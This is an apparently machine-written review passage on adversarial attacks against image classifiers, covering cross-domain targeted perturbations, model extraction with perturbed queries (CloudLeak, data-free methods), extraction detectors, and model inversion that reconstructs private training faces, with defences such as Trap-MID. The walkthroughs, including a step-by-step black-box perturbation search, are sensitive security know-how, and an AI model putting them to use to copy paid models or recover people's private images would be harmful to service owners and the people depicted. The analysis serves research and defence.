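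TTP matched the surrogate's final outputs, where images of one class are most alike. Gonçalves and colleagues used an intermediate layer instead. Matching the final outputs lowered their success on new classes, probably because the final layers are organised around the surrogate's own classes. Early layers also did badly because they contain too little information about what an object is.

The generator was trained on 200 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then used to attack classifiers trained on seven other datasets. CGNC and GAKer are earlier generators that can also aim at several classes. CGNC takes a text description of the target, while GAKer takes an image but relies on the surrogate's final layers. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, as were the victims for birds, aircraft and cars. These are the targeted success rates.

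| Victim's training data | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Aircraft models | 1.7% | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| Car models | 0.6% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

The baseline for the last three rows is 10%, because an attack that drove every image into the same class, whatever the target, would succeed that often when averaged over ten targets. CGNC's results are almost exactly 10%. CD-MTA is clearly better only on house numbers, and it is worse on STL-10. The figures for birds, aircraft and cars are more convincing. With 200 bird species, an attack that ignored the target would succeed about 0.5% of the time, while CD-MTA succeeded 9.1% of the time. Its highest rate across all the victim networks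 was 21.1%, against a different network trained on aircraft.

Targeted cross-domain attacks on Places365 models predate CD-MTA, although Gonçalves and colleagues say that cross-domain attacks were previously possible only in untargeted form. Several of the Places365 attacks had much higher success rates than CD-MTA, but they needed queries to the victim model and a well-matched proxy for each target, and the published pairs were chosen for their strong matches. CD-MTA was tested on every class in each dataset and computes perturbations without querying the victim.

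They also tested the 800 ImageNet classes that the generator had not trained on. In one check for overfitting, they measured how many of the perturbed images that victim models misclassified were assigned to one of the 200 training classes. With random noise, the share was about 20%, as expected if errors were spread evenly over 1,000 classes. With CGNC and GAKer it was about 30%, so these methods tended to steer images toward their training classes. CD-MTA's share was close to that of random noise.

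This test also allows a rough comparison with attacks that had the target data, because TTP used some of the same surrogates and victims with the same budget:

| Surrogate and victim | TTP, real images of each target class | CD-MTA, one example image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 81.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 56.9% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 44.1% |
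| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 57.1% | 48.9% |

TTP trained a separate generator for each of ten classes, while CD-MTA used one generator for all 800. The comparison still makes CD-MTA look stronger as a cross-domain attack than it is, because its surrogate was trained on ImageNet. The surrogate had already seen the 800 classes, although the generator had not, which is a milder form of the leakage that Gonçalves and colleagues criticise. On datasets new to both the generator and the surrogate, CD-MTA's success rate with the same ResNet-50 surrogate was between 4.0% and 21.1%, compared with roughly 80% for TTP on two victim models trained on ImageNet. Training with three surrogates at once added about five percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars.

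CD-MTA also needs some target data, since the attacker must supply at least one picture of the target class. In the experiments, these pictures came from the test portion of the victim's dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the requirement is realistic because someone who wants to impersonate a particular person to a face-recognition system will usually have a photograph of that person.

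## Perturbed queries used to copy a model

Targeted transfer attacks need a surrogate model that has learned something close to the victim's classes. In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker builds one by submitting images to the victim, recording the labels or probabilities it returns, and training a new network on these pairs. The attacker may want the copy itself, to replace a service that charges for each query, or may use it for further attacks, such as reconstructing private training data.

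*PRADA* (2018) describes the general process. The attacker has the victim model label a set of seed images and trains a surrogate on the labeled images. In later rounds, the attacker uses the surrogate to generate synthetic images that cover more of the input space, has the victim label those too, and retrains the surrogate.

Adversarial perturbations are one way to generate the new images. The victim labels each image after it is perturbed, unlike in the mislabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, so a perturbation that fails to transfer still gives a correct example of the victim's behaviour. It may even be more useful than one that transfers, since it reveals a point where the surrogate and the victim disagree.

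*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely the surrogate matches the victim. In practice, this is the share of test images that both models label the same way. Accuracy instead compares the surrogate's labels with the true ones. Two models that are each 90% accurate could agree on anything from 80% to 100% of the images, depending on how many of the same mistakes they make.

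### Why unrelated images can be poor queries

A classifier returns an answer for any image, but it may give nearly all unrelated images the same answer. If a victim model returns only labels and its ten classes come up equally often, each answer carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. If 90% of the answers are one class and the rest are split evenly among the other nine, each answer carries about 0.8 bits on average.

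An attacker may also learn little about the boundary from varied answers. Suppose a victim model's label depends on one number between 0 and 1 and changes at 0.62. A hundred queries below 0.3 show only that any change happens at a higher value, while two queries at 0.60 and 0.65 locate it to within 0.05.

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, tested how much the coverage of the queries matters. Their victim classified Fashion-MNIST clothing and returned probabilities. When they queried it only with shirts and bags, the surrogate still recognised 68.7% of test images from the other eight classes, presumably because the victim also gives a shirt some probability of being a coat or a dress. When they kept only images for which the victim's confidence in those eight classes was at most 10%, the figure fell to 16.9%. The surrogate's accuracy therefore depended more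 on the range of the victim's answers than on the range of subjects in the queries.

By the same logic, unrelated images can work if they produce varied outputs. Zhang, Fang and Shi queried the clothing classifier with handwritten digits, and the surrogate reached 66.7% accuracy on clothing. Both datasets contain small greyscale images, so this result may not carry over to photographs.

### CloudLeak and FeatureFool

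Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, set out to copy large image classifiers behind commercial services with few queries. Their perturbation method, FeatureFool, compares a seed image x with a guide image g from another class. In simplified form, it solves

minimise d(x′, x) + λ · max(D(φ(x′), φ(g)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x)) + M, 0)

where d measures the change in the pixels, φ gives the activations at a hidden layer, D is a distance between activations, λ is a weight and M is a margin. The max term reaches zero once the perturbed image is closer to the guide than to the seed by M in feature space. If the seed and guide are 10 units apart and the image moves straight from one to the other, this happens 5 + M/2 units from the seed. The method of Sabour and colleagues pulls the activations as close as possible to the guide's, whereas FeatureFool can stop around halfway.

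The perturbation is meant to move a query close to the victim's decision boundary. Yu and colleagues justify this with the example of a linear two-class victim that takes p input variables. In that case, p suitable points on the boundary determine it exactly, while randomly scattered points determine it much less efficiently. But the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate, so the query lies at best near the surrogate's boundary, which may be far from the victim's early in the attack.

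The attack also uses active learning, a technique for choosing which examples are worth labelling. It selects the candidates with the lowest classification confidence. The victim model then labels them, a task normally done by a person.

The attacker builds the surrogate by transfer learning, starting with a network already trained on another task, such as ImageNet classification or face recognition, and retraining only the last few layers. Because the network can already extract visual features, the attacker needs the queries only to train it to relate those features to the victim's classes. As the surrogate improves, the attacker uses it to compute the next round of perturbations.

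All the reported case studies used seed images that matched the victim model's task. Yu and colleagues used traffic signs against a traffic-sign classifier, flowers against a flower classifier, faces against an emotion classifier, and a mix of offensive and harmless pictures against a content-moderation model. They avoided irrelevant images because, they say, such images produce noisy labels. The companies' training data for the emotion and moderation models was unknown, so the seeds for those two models may have looked different from it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) also lists CloudLeak among attacks that use data from the victim's own distribution or problem domain. CloudLeak is therefore evidence about perturbing relevant images and does not show whether the method would work from unrelated ones.

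### How few queries it needed

CloudLeak's comparison table lists about 3,000 queries to copy a victim model with about 200 million parameters. It lists about 7,000 for an earlier attack that had low accuracy, and about 66,000, 100,000 and 111,000 for others. These counts exaggerate the improvement because they come from attacks on different models. When Yu and colleagues ran earlier methods against the same flower classifier, the attack listed at 66,000 queries reached 78.9% accuracy with 3,000. The one listed at 7,000 reached 81.8% with 2,550, compared with 88.1% for FeatureFool.

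In the four main case studies, the FeatureFool surrogates reached 97% to 99% of their victims' accuracy with 1,500 to 2,550 queries. This ratio does not measure how often a surrogate and its victim give the same prediction. The traffic-sign victim was 77.9% accurate and its surrogate 76.1%, so the two could have given the same prediction on anywhere from 54% to 98% of the test images.

### Perturbations or pretraining?

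The paper's comparisons with other queries help to separate the effect of the perturbations, because each comparison uses the same pretrained network as the surrogate's starting point. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy with unperturbed images chosen at random, with PGD, with Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), and with FeatureFool:

| Victim (accuracy) | Queries | Random images | PGD | C&W | FeatureFool |
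|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (77.9%) | 1,290 | 45.3% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 66.9% |
| Traffic signs | 2,150 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Flowers (90.7%) | 1,530 | 64.0% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Flowers | 2,550 | 79.2% | 83.2% | 89.2% | 88.1% |
| Moderation (92.1%) | 1,000 | 72.3% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| Moderation | 1,500 | 76.1% | 78.5% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Emotions (72.1%) | 1,360 | 43.1% | 50.2% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
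| Emotions | 2,000 | 58.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 70.8% |

At the largest query budgets, copies trained on random images reached 81% to 90% of the victim's accuracy. FeatureFool added 6 to 16 percentage points. Its use of internal features contributed little of that gain, since C&W came within two points of it in all four cases and beat it in two.

FeatureFool saved more queries against some models than others. Against the moderation model, it did as well with 500 queries as random images did with 1,500. Against the traffic-sign and flower models, its accuracy at the middle budget was still below that of random images at the largest budget, so it saved less than 40% of the queries. Its accuracy advantage was greater on Google's service, where 2,550 random flower images gave 60.1% accuracy and FeatureFool gave 88.1%. Yu and colleagues do not explain why random images did 19 points worse there than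 on Microsoft's service with the same flower dataset.

CloudLeak has no comparison with a surrogate that wasn't pretrained, so it does not show how much pretraining contributed. Zhang, Fang and Shi made that comparison without perturbations, using 10,000 images to query a victim that recognised 256 kinds of object with 78.4% accuracy. A surrogate pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while the same architecture with random starting weights reached 20.1%. Much larger query sets can make up for the lack of pretraining. Against an ImageNet victim, a surrogate without pretraining went from 18.1% with 100,000 queries to 77.8% with a million.

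*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports a smaller gap. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.3% accuracy and a small network trained from scratch reached 50.4%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 95.3% and 90.5%. The architectures also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

These experiments used different victim models from CloudLeak's, so comparing the results can't separate the effect of pretraining the surrogate from that of the perturbations. Still, pretraining is probably the main reason a few thousand queries were enough, with the perturbations reducing the number further. The same problem affects much of the field. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and finds that only 18 state whether the surrogate was pretrained. It also groups the papers by what they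 assume the attacker knows, and the largest group of comparable papers has at most 11.

Perturbations can also help without pretraining, even when the seeds are random noise. In another experiment, Zhang, Fang and Shi used the surrogate to perturb noise toward a chosen mix of class probabilities, explicitly aiming to add non-robust features. A second network learned which mix and perturbation size to try next. With 10,000 queries to a clothing classifier, surrogate accuracy was 32.9% with plain noise, 44.2% with perturbations chosen at random and 54.7% with the learned choices. About half the gain came from perturbing the noise and half from choosing the perturbations well. Starting from 20 unlabelled pictures of clothing raised the best result to about 75%, so relevant seeds added about as much accuracy as the perturbations.

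### Natural and synthetic alternatives

An attacker can also select natural images without perturbing them, or generate images from nothing. *Attackers Can Do Better* compares three sources at equal budgets: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a related dataset with the same ten classes) and pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch that returned only labels, and the surrogate was a pretrained ResNet-18. These are the fidelity figures on CIFAR-10 test images:

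| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

A thousand images from the victim's own distribution produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. Testing on generated images also overstated the copy's accuracy. The surrogate trained on all 45,000 was 95.1% accurate on held-out generated images but only 77.1% accurate on real ones. With CINIC-10, an attacker would instead have underestimated the copy's accuracy.

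Evidence on unrelated natural images is harder to interpret. *Attackers Can Do Better* points out that an earlier study found that unrelated images worked better than relevant ones in some settings, but had used significantly more of them. A large collection of supposedly unrelated photographs also often includes some of the victim model's classes.

Other attacks train a generator from scratch during the extraction to turn random numbers into images on which two or more surrogates disagree. At least one of those surrogates must then differ from the victim, so training on the victim's label will correct it. The generated images lie between several models' boundaries, rather than near one model's boundary as in FeatureFool, and producing them requires no seed image or pretrained network.

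The drawback is that training is unstable, because each update to the generator changes the distribution of the queries, and the surrogate can lose accuracy on real images as it adapts. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows this with DisGUIDE, the leading earlier method. On CIFAR-10, its surrogate was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million, and an attacker with no real images to test on cannot tell which version to keep.

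Their own method, MetaDFME, tries to keep the query distribution steadier. In each round, it makes a temporary copy of the generator, adapts the copy to the current surrogates in two steps and uses it to produce queries. It then moves the original generator's weights θ part of the way toward the adapted weights θ̂:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

Here ε is a learning rate, not a perturbation budget. The original generator should learn what successful queries have in common, so each round needs only a small adjustment. After 10 million queries, MetaDFME's surrogate reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE and 95.6% for the victim. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.4%, 50.2% and 77.3%, in the same order.

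Nguyen and colleagues measured stability with 95% confidence intervals for the average accuracy in each quarter of the attack. In the last quarter on CIFAR-10, these were 83.0% ± 0.4 for MetaDFME and 80.9% ± 0.7 for DisGUIDE. In the first quarter, MetaDFME fluctuated more. An interval for an average is narrower than the range of individual results, so an attacker who stops at a random moment faces more uncertainty than these intervals show.

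Ten million queries is 200 per image in the CIFAR-10 training set. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* finds that attacks without real data typically need more than 100 queries per training image, and concludes that they are currently impractical against complex tasks. CloudLeak needed only a few thousand queries, but it relied on relevant images and a pretrained network, which these attackers lack.

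### Detecting extraction queries

A service can look for queries that do not resemble its training data. For each class, the detector *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) selects reference images from the training images that the victim model classifies with high confidence. It then measures how far each query is from the reference images of its predicted class at several of the model's layers. A small classifier turns these distances into a verdict, and FDINET averages the verdicts over a batch of queries from the same customer.

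The tests covered four victims and six attacks, two of each type. These are the ranges of detection rates for batches of 50 queries:

| Type of query | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images | 89.9%–97.1% |
| Natural images from related datasets | 80.3%–100% |
| Images from a trained generator | 97.4%–100% |

The false alarm rate never exceeded 4.1%. The older PRADA detector, which checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution, caught none of the attacks in batches of 50 queries. With batches of 500, it caught at least 97% of the perturbed batches but at most 39% of the other batches.

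The result for natural images probably overstates the detector's performance, because Yao and colleagues trained it on other images from some of the same datasets that the attacks used. The result for perturbed images does not have this problem. Those attacks started from a small batch of the victim's own training images, yet the detector still flagged their queries as unusual. The perturbations moved the images away from the training distribution while making them more informative about the victim. CloudLeak was not among the six attacks, and its queries might be harder to detect because FeatureFool keeps them close to a relevant seed and pulls their features toward another real image.

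## Perturbed out-of-domain images used to reconstruct private training data

Model extraction uses a victim model's outputs to copy the model, while model inversion uses them to recover private training images, such as the faces a face-recognition system learned from. One way to invert a model is to train a second network to turn the victim's outputs back into images. Training this network takes many images, and because the victim's are private, the attacker has to use others, such as photographs of other people. Adversarial perturbations can make these photographs more useful, because a small change to a photograph can greatly change the victim's output.

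### Running a classifier in reverse

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, developed this attack for black-box access. The attacker submits each of their own images x to the victim F and records the output F(x), a list of class probabilities. They then train an inversion network I to recover the image from the list, by minimising the reconstruction loss

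L_r = average over x of ‖x − I(F(x))‖²

The attacker gives the network the victim's output for an image the attacker has never seen. Getting that output can be easy, because people often post their scores from face-rating apps on social media.

The face classifier in these experiments reduced 4,096 pixel values to 530 probabilities, so many different images could produce the same output. The inversion network fills in the missing detail from what it learned in training. In one example, the private photograph showed a face from the side. The network reconstructed the face from the front when given only the 10 or 50 highest probabilities, and from the side when given the 100 highest.

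The quality of the reconstructions therefore depends heavily on the attacker's choice of images. Yang and colleagues used three sets of images to attack the classifier, whose 530 people came from FaceScrub, a dataset of photographs of actors. Other photographs from FaceScrub gave the best reconstructions. CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity photographs from which they had removed everyone who also appears in FaceScrub, came second and still produced recognisable faces. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave poor results. With handwritten digits, a network trained on five digits could reconstruct the other five fairly accurately, while one trained on CIFAR-10 again did badly. The evidence for this ranking is a set of pictures, without error figures.

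Yang and colleagues suggest that a face classifier cannot extract meaningful features from a picture of a truck, so its outputs contain too little information to learn from. Even a modest mismatch between the attacker's data and the private data can make reconstructions worse. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) studies attackers who see a network's internal activations instead of its final output. At one late block, reconstructions of MNIST digits were fairly good when the attacker trained on MNIST, but much worse when the attacker trained on EMNIST or KMNIST, two other datasets of handwritten characters.

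Photographs of people outside the training set can improve reconstruction even when the attacker has the private images. When Yang and colleagues trained the inversion network on the victim model's own training images, its average error on FaceScrub test images was 0.107. Adding CelebA images reduced the error to 0.008. The victim model probably assigns high confidence to nearly all of its own training images, so its outputs for them vary less than its outputs for photographs of other people.

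### Why pixel error neglects the class

A classifier can mislabel a reconstruction that looks right to a person. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier trained on the private images assigns to the correct class. They cite an earlier test in which the basic inversion network scored less than 2%.

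They blame the reconstruction loss. Suppose an image is the sum of a class-related part, which determines the classifier's answer, and a class-redundant part, which contains everything else. Earlier work that separated the two found that pixel values vary much less in the class-related part. If the network's guess for a pixel is a random draw from the correct normal distribution, the expected squared error is 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 0.3 in the redundant part and 0.05 in the class-related part, the errors are 0.18 and 0.005. Getting a redundant pixel right therefore lowers the loss 36 times as much, so training concentrates on the redundant part. (A network that minimises squared error would guess the mean instead of drawing at random. This halves both errors but leaves the ratio the same.)

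A reconstruction with a small pixel error can also be assigned the wrong class. If the private image is near a decision boundary, the reconstruction can fall on the other side, as an adversarial example does.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add a semantic loss, which compares the victim's answer for the reconstruction x̂ with a label y for the original:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · CE(F(x̂), y)

CE is cross-entropy, and λ is the weight of the semantic loss. Training requires the gradient of F, which black-box access doesn't provide, so the attacker replaces F with a surrogate F′, called a shadow model. They train F′ on the image–output pairs they have already collected, which requires no further queries.

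A stranger's photograph also has no correct label y, because it belongs to none of the victim model's classes. Zhou and colleagues use the victim model's whole output instead. If the victim model assigns the photograph a 60% probability of being one person and 40% of being another, the semantic loss is lowest when the shadow model assigns the same probabilities to the reconstruction.

### A substitute for the missing label

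The other change is to add perturbed images to the training set. The inversion network then trains on pairs of images that look alike but produce different outputs, which should teach it the details that affect the victim model's outputs.

A stranger's photograph has no correct label, so the attack can only push it away from the victim model's own prediction. The top class alone doesn't reliably show when the attack has succeeded. In a test with MNIST, random noise alone changed the top class for most out-of-domain images.

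Zhou and colleagues replace the single label with a *k-pseudo-label*, the unordered set of the k most probable classes. A perturbation succeeds only if the new set shares no class with the old one. Random noise hardly affected these pseudo-labels, and they became more stable as k increased. A larger k also makes the search harder, because the perturbation has to displace more classes. k cannot exceed half the number of classes, because any two sets would then overlap. The experiments show k's effect on label stability, but not on attack accuracy.

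### The search for a perturbation

Zhou and colleagues adapted SimBA, a 2019 method by Guo and colleagues, to find perturbations with black-box access. SimBA uses only the victim model's output probabilities.

1. Query the victim with the image, record the set S of its top k classes, and compute their average probability.
2. Pick a random direction q from a set of perpendicular directions, so that different steps do not cancel out.
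3. Query the victim with the image moved by −εq, where ε is the step size. If this raises the average probability of the classes in S, try +εq instead.
4. Keep the first move that does not raise the average. If both raise it, leave the image unchanged.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the top k classes no longer overlap with S, or after a maximum number of rounds.

(The paper's pseudocode averages over the perturbed image's own top classes, which would flatten the output instead of pushing it away from S. The steps above follow the paper's text.)

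Suppose the victim recognises ten people, k is 2, and the attacker submits a photograph of an eleventh person. The search might go like this:

| Stage | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Other six, total | Average of 3 and 4 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 3 and 4 |
| After one accepted move | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3 and 4 |
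| Later | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 5 and 4 |
| End | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 5 and 2 |

In the third row, person 5 has the highest probability, but person 4 is still in the top two, so the search continues. It stops when persons 5 and 2 have replaced both original classes in the top two. With k = 1, it would have stopped as soon as anyone overtook person 3, which random noise alone might have caused.

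The search pushes the photograph away from the victim model's first prediction without favouring any other class, including persons 5 and 2. The attacker therefore cannot use it to target a chosen person, but doesn't need to, because the inversion network has to learn about all the classes.

### Why the new output becomes the label

The attacker records the victim's output for the perturbed image and adds the pair to the training set. Adversarial training instead keeps the original label, which teaches a classifier to ignore the perturbation, whereas the inversion network must respond to it. Given the victim's different outputs for two nearly identical photographs, the network must produce pictures for which the shadow model's outputs also differ.

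The reconstruction loss is nearly the same for the two pictures, so the perturbed images help only when combined with the semantic loss. As in the mislabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the useful signal is in the perturbation rather than the photograph's visible content.

### Attack accuracy with and without each component

For faces, Zhou and colleagues trained the victim on 100 people from FaceScrub and gave the attacker photographs of 100 others. For digits, the victim learned 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The victims were small convolutional networks, the shadow model was a ResNet-18, and a VGG-11 judged the reconstructions. These are the results with λ = 0.01 for the semantic loss:

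| Training method | Face error | Face accuracy | Digit error | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss only | 0.203 | 12.4% | 0.882 | 72.5% |
| With semantic loss | 0.211 | 20.4% | 0.885 | 90.4% |
| With semantic loss and perturbed images | 0.240 | 31.7% | 0.887 | 94.1% |

The perturbed images raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on faces. On digits, where the semantic loss had already produced most of the improvement, they raised it by 4 points, or by 12 with a weaker semantic loss (λ = 0.001). Adding the images also enlarged the training set, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the larger set from that of the perturbations.

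Some of the improvement is visible in the reconstructed images. Given the victim model's output for a 3, the basic network produced something closer to an 8, which was one of the digits in the attacker's training images. The full method produced something like a 3, although its training images contained no 3s.

It is less clear that the face reconstructions moved closer to the private images. Pixel error rose along with accuracy, and the semantic loss rewards any pattern that the shadow model accepts, including non-robust features that other classifiers share. The results also depended on which networks the attacker and the evaluator used. When the evaluator was a small convolutional network, accuracy was 65.7% with a shadow model of the same architecture and 29.5% with a ResNet-18. When the evaluator was a VGG-11, accuracy was 31.8% with either shadow model, well above the basic network's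 12.4%, so part of the gain carries over to an unrelated architecture.

### The cost of the search

Each round of the search takes up to two queries, so a limit of 200 rounds allows about 400 queries per image. For 10,000 images, that would be up to four million queries, compared with 10,000 for the basic attack. Zhou and colleagues report the limit on rounds but not the total number of queries.

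They also ran the search on the shadow model, which the attacker can query freely. The table compares the two approaches on faces with a step size of 0.2. "Search success" is the share of images that reached a different pseudo-label.

| Maximum rounds | Search success, victim | Attack accuracy, victim | Search success, shadow | Attack accuracy, shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.9% | 32.9% | 69.2% | 31.5% |
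| 200 | 81.7% | 34.9% | 71.6% | 33.3% |
| 500 | 89.8% | 33.0% | 85.1% | 26.9% |
| 1,000 | 96.6% | 19.9% | 97.5% | 28.6% |

At 200 rounds, searching on the shadow model lowered accuracy by less than two points, although the perturbations were about twice as large. The shadow model must therefore have already learned, from the original queries, most of what the perturbed images contribute. Zhou and colleagues describe this version as needing no extra queries, which is true only if the shadow model also supplies the new labels. Getting them from the victim takes one more query per image.

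More successful searches did not produce better training data. With 1,000 rounds on the victim, nearly every perturbation succeeded, but attack accuracy was no better than with the semantic loss alone. Changing the step size at 200 rounds moved accuracy between 24.7% and 34.9% without a clear pattern, so Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning the settings by hand. A real attacker would find such tuning difficult, because measuring attack accuracy requires a classifier trained on the private images.

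In both experiments, the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the private ones and showed different people or digits in the same style. Zhou and colleagues did not test a larger gap between the two sets of images, such as attacking a face classifier with CIFAR-10. Perturbing a picture of a truck might well produce varied outputs from a face classifier, but the inversion network would still have been trained only on pictures of vehicles and animals, with no examples of faces.

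### Using an image generator to bridge the gap

A pretrained image generator can supply that knowledge. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) uses StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. With white-box access, the attacker adjusts the latent vector until the victim model classifies the generated face as a chosen person. Unlike the inversion network, this attack doesn't need the victim model's output for a private photograph, but it produces a typical picture of the person rather than a reconstruction of a particular photograph.

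Restricting the search to generated faces does not rule out adversarial examples. Struppek and colleagues show three faces that look very different from the target person and from one another, yet the victim model assigned all three to that person with confidence close to 1. They filter out such images by randomly cropping and resizing each result 100 times and keeping the results with the highest average confidence. Without this filter, attack accuracy in one test fell from 94.0% to 80.5%.

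*Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) adapted the attack to black-box access with CG-MI, which searches for the latent vector without gradients. StyleGAN2 converts its random input into an intermediate vector and then turns that into an image. Searching over the intermediate vectors directly gave an attack accuracy of 0.03%, compared with 77.9% for searching over the original inputs. The direct search left the region that corresponds to natural faces and found images that the victim model classified as the target identity but the evaluator model did not.

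Both papers tested a generator trained on FFHQ, a set of modern portrait photographs, and one trained on MetFaces, which contains faces from works of art. The victims in the table are a ResNet-152 for Plug & Play and a ResNet-18 for CG-MI:

| Attack | Victim's training data | Accuracy with FFHQ | Accuracy with MetFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play (white-box) | FaceScrub | 92.7% | 73.1% |
| Plug & Play (white-box) | CelebA | 80.6% | 39.6% |
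| CG-MI (black-box) | FaceScrub | 90.9% | 59.2% |
| CG-MI (black-box) | CelebA | 77.9% | 24.4% |

Faces from paintings and sculptures were enough to recover many of the identities, but the attack succeeded far less often as the domain gap widened. Struppek and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited variety of faces in MetFaces.

An attacker can also combine a generator with the learning-based approach. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*, trained a network, P2I, to convert the victim model's output into a latent vector for a StyleGAN generator. To reconstruct a person, the attacker picks the public photographs that the victim model misclassifies as that person with the highest confidence, slightly raises the person's probability in each output, converts the outputs to latent vectors with P2I, and averages the vectors. Like the attack of Zhou and colleagues,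 this one starts from out-of-domain images, but it changes the victim model's outputs rather than the images.

The paper's comparison also puts numbers on how the basic inversion network copes with distribution shift. The victims were trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, and the attacker used either other people from CelebA or FFHQ:

| Victim | P2I, CelebA | P2I, FFHQ | Basic network, CelebA | Basic network, FFHQ |
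|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 35% | 7.5% | 1% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.5% | 46% | 4.1% | 1% |
| Face.evoLVe | 83.0% | 50% | 11.1% | 1% |

Moving to FFHQ roughly halved P2I's accuracy and reduced the basic network's to almost zero. P2I used about 130,000 queries to attack 300 people, compared with 36 million for an earlier black-box attack based on reinforcement learning. However, much of its success depends on another pretrained network, a face-recognition model. During training, P2I compares the features this model extracts from the original and reconstructed images. Without this comparison, accuracy in one test fell from 49% to 3%.

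These figures are not directly comparable with the 31.7% that Zhou and colleagues achieved on faces, because the victim models, the evaluators and the number of people all differ. There is much stronger evidence that the generator-based attacks work across datasets, but they need a good generator for the type of image being reconstructed, which an attacker may not have outside popular subjects such as faces.

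### Defences

Zhou and colleagues expected adversarial training to weaken their attack, since it makes perturbations harder to find. On digits, training with a small perturbation budget of 0.02 reduced attack accuracy, but a budget of 0.3 raised it and could make the reconstructions more like the private digits. The attacker can also use larger perturbations, because the training images don't need to look unmodified.

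Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, tested a defence under distribution shift. They give each class y a hidden pattern k_y, called a trigger, and train the victim to answer y whenever an image contains it:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αk_y

A small α keeps the pattern faint. An inversion attack that searches for images the victim model assigns to y then tends to find the trigger instead of the person's face. Against PLG-MI, a strong white-box attack, the defence reduced attack accuracy from 95.8% to 6.2%, while the victim model's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.4%. The detector found triggers in 78.7% of the reconstructed images.

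They then gave the attacker the typical activations that the triggers produce, so that the attack could steer away from them. They measured how far the reconstructions were from the nearest private image in an evaluator's feature space, where a larger distance means less leakage. Without the defence, the distance was 1,174 when the attacker used other people from CelebA. With the defence, these were the distances:

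| Attacker's images | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2,056 | 1,400 |
| FFHQ | 2,227 | 1,790 |

The adapted attack removed most of the protection when the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the private ones, but less when they came from FFHQ. Its results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 382 and 324. Liu and Chen argue that distribution shift makes the private features harder to recover, so the attack is more likely to recover the triggers instead.

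More recent tests suggest that the standard attack figures overstate the protection. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) replaced the Plug & Play attack's loss and increased its learning rate tenfold. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, these changes raised attack accuracy against Trap-MID from 40.1% to 87.3%, close to the 96.9% they achieved against an undefended model. The attacker did not need to know about the triggers.

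The choice of evaluator can matter just as much. When Smith and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a standard evaluator recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained evaluator recognised 90.1% of the same images. When they used the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, leakage rose with adversarial robustness across most of the defences and training methods they tested, which fits the digit results for the larger budget. They leave open whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making the model easier to fool.

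## Turning common-class images into training data for rare classes

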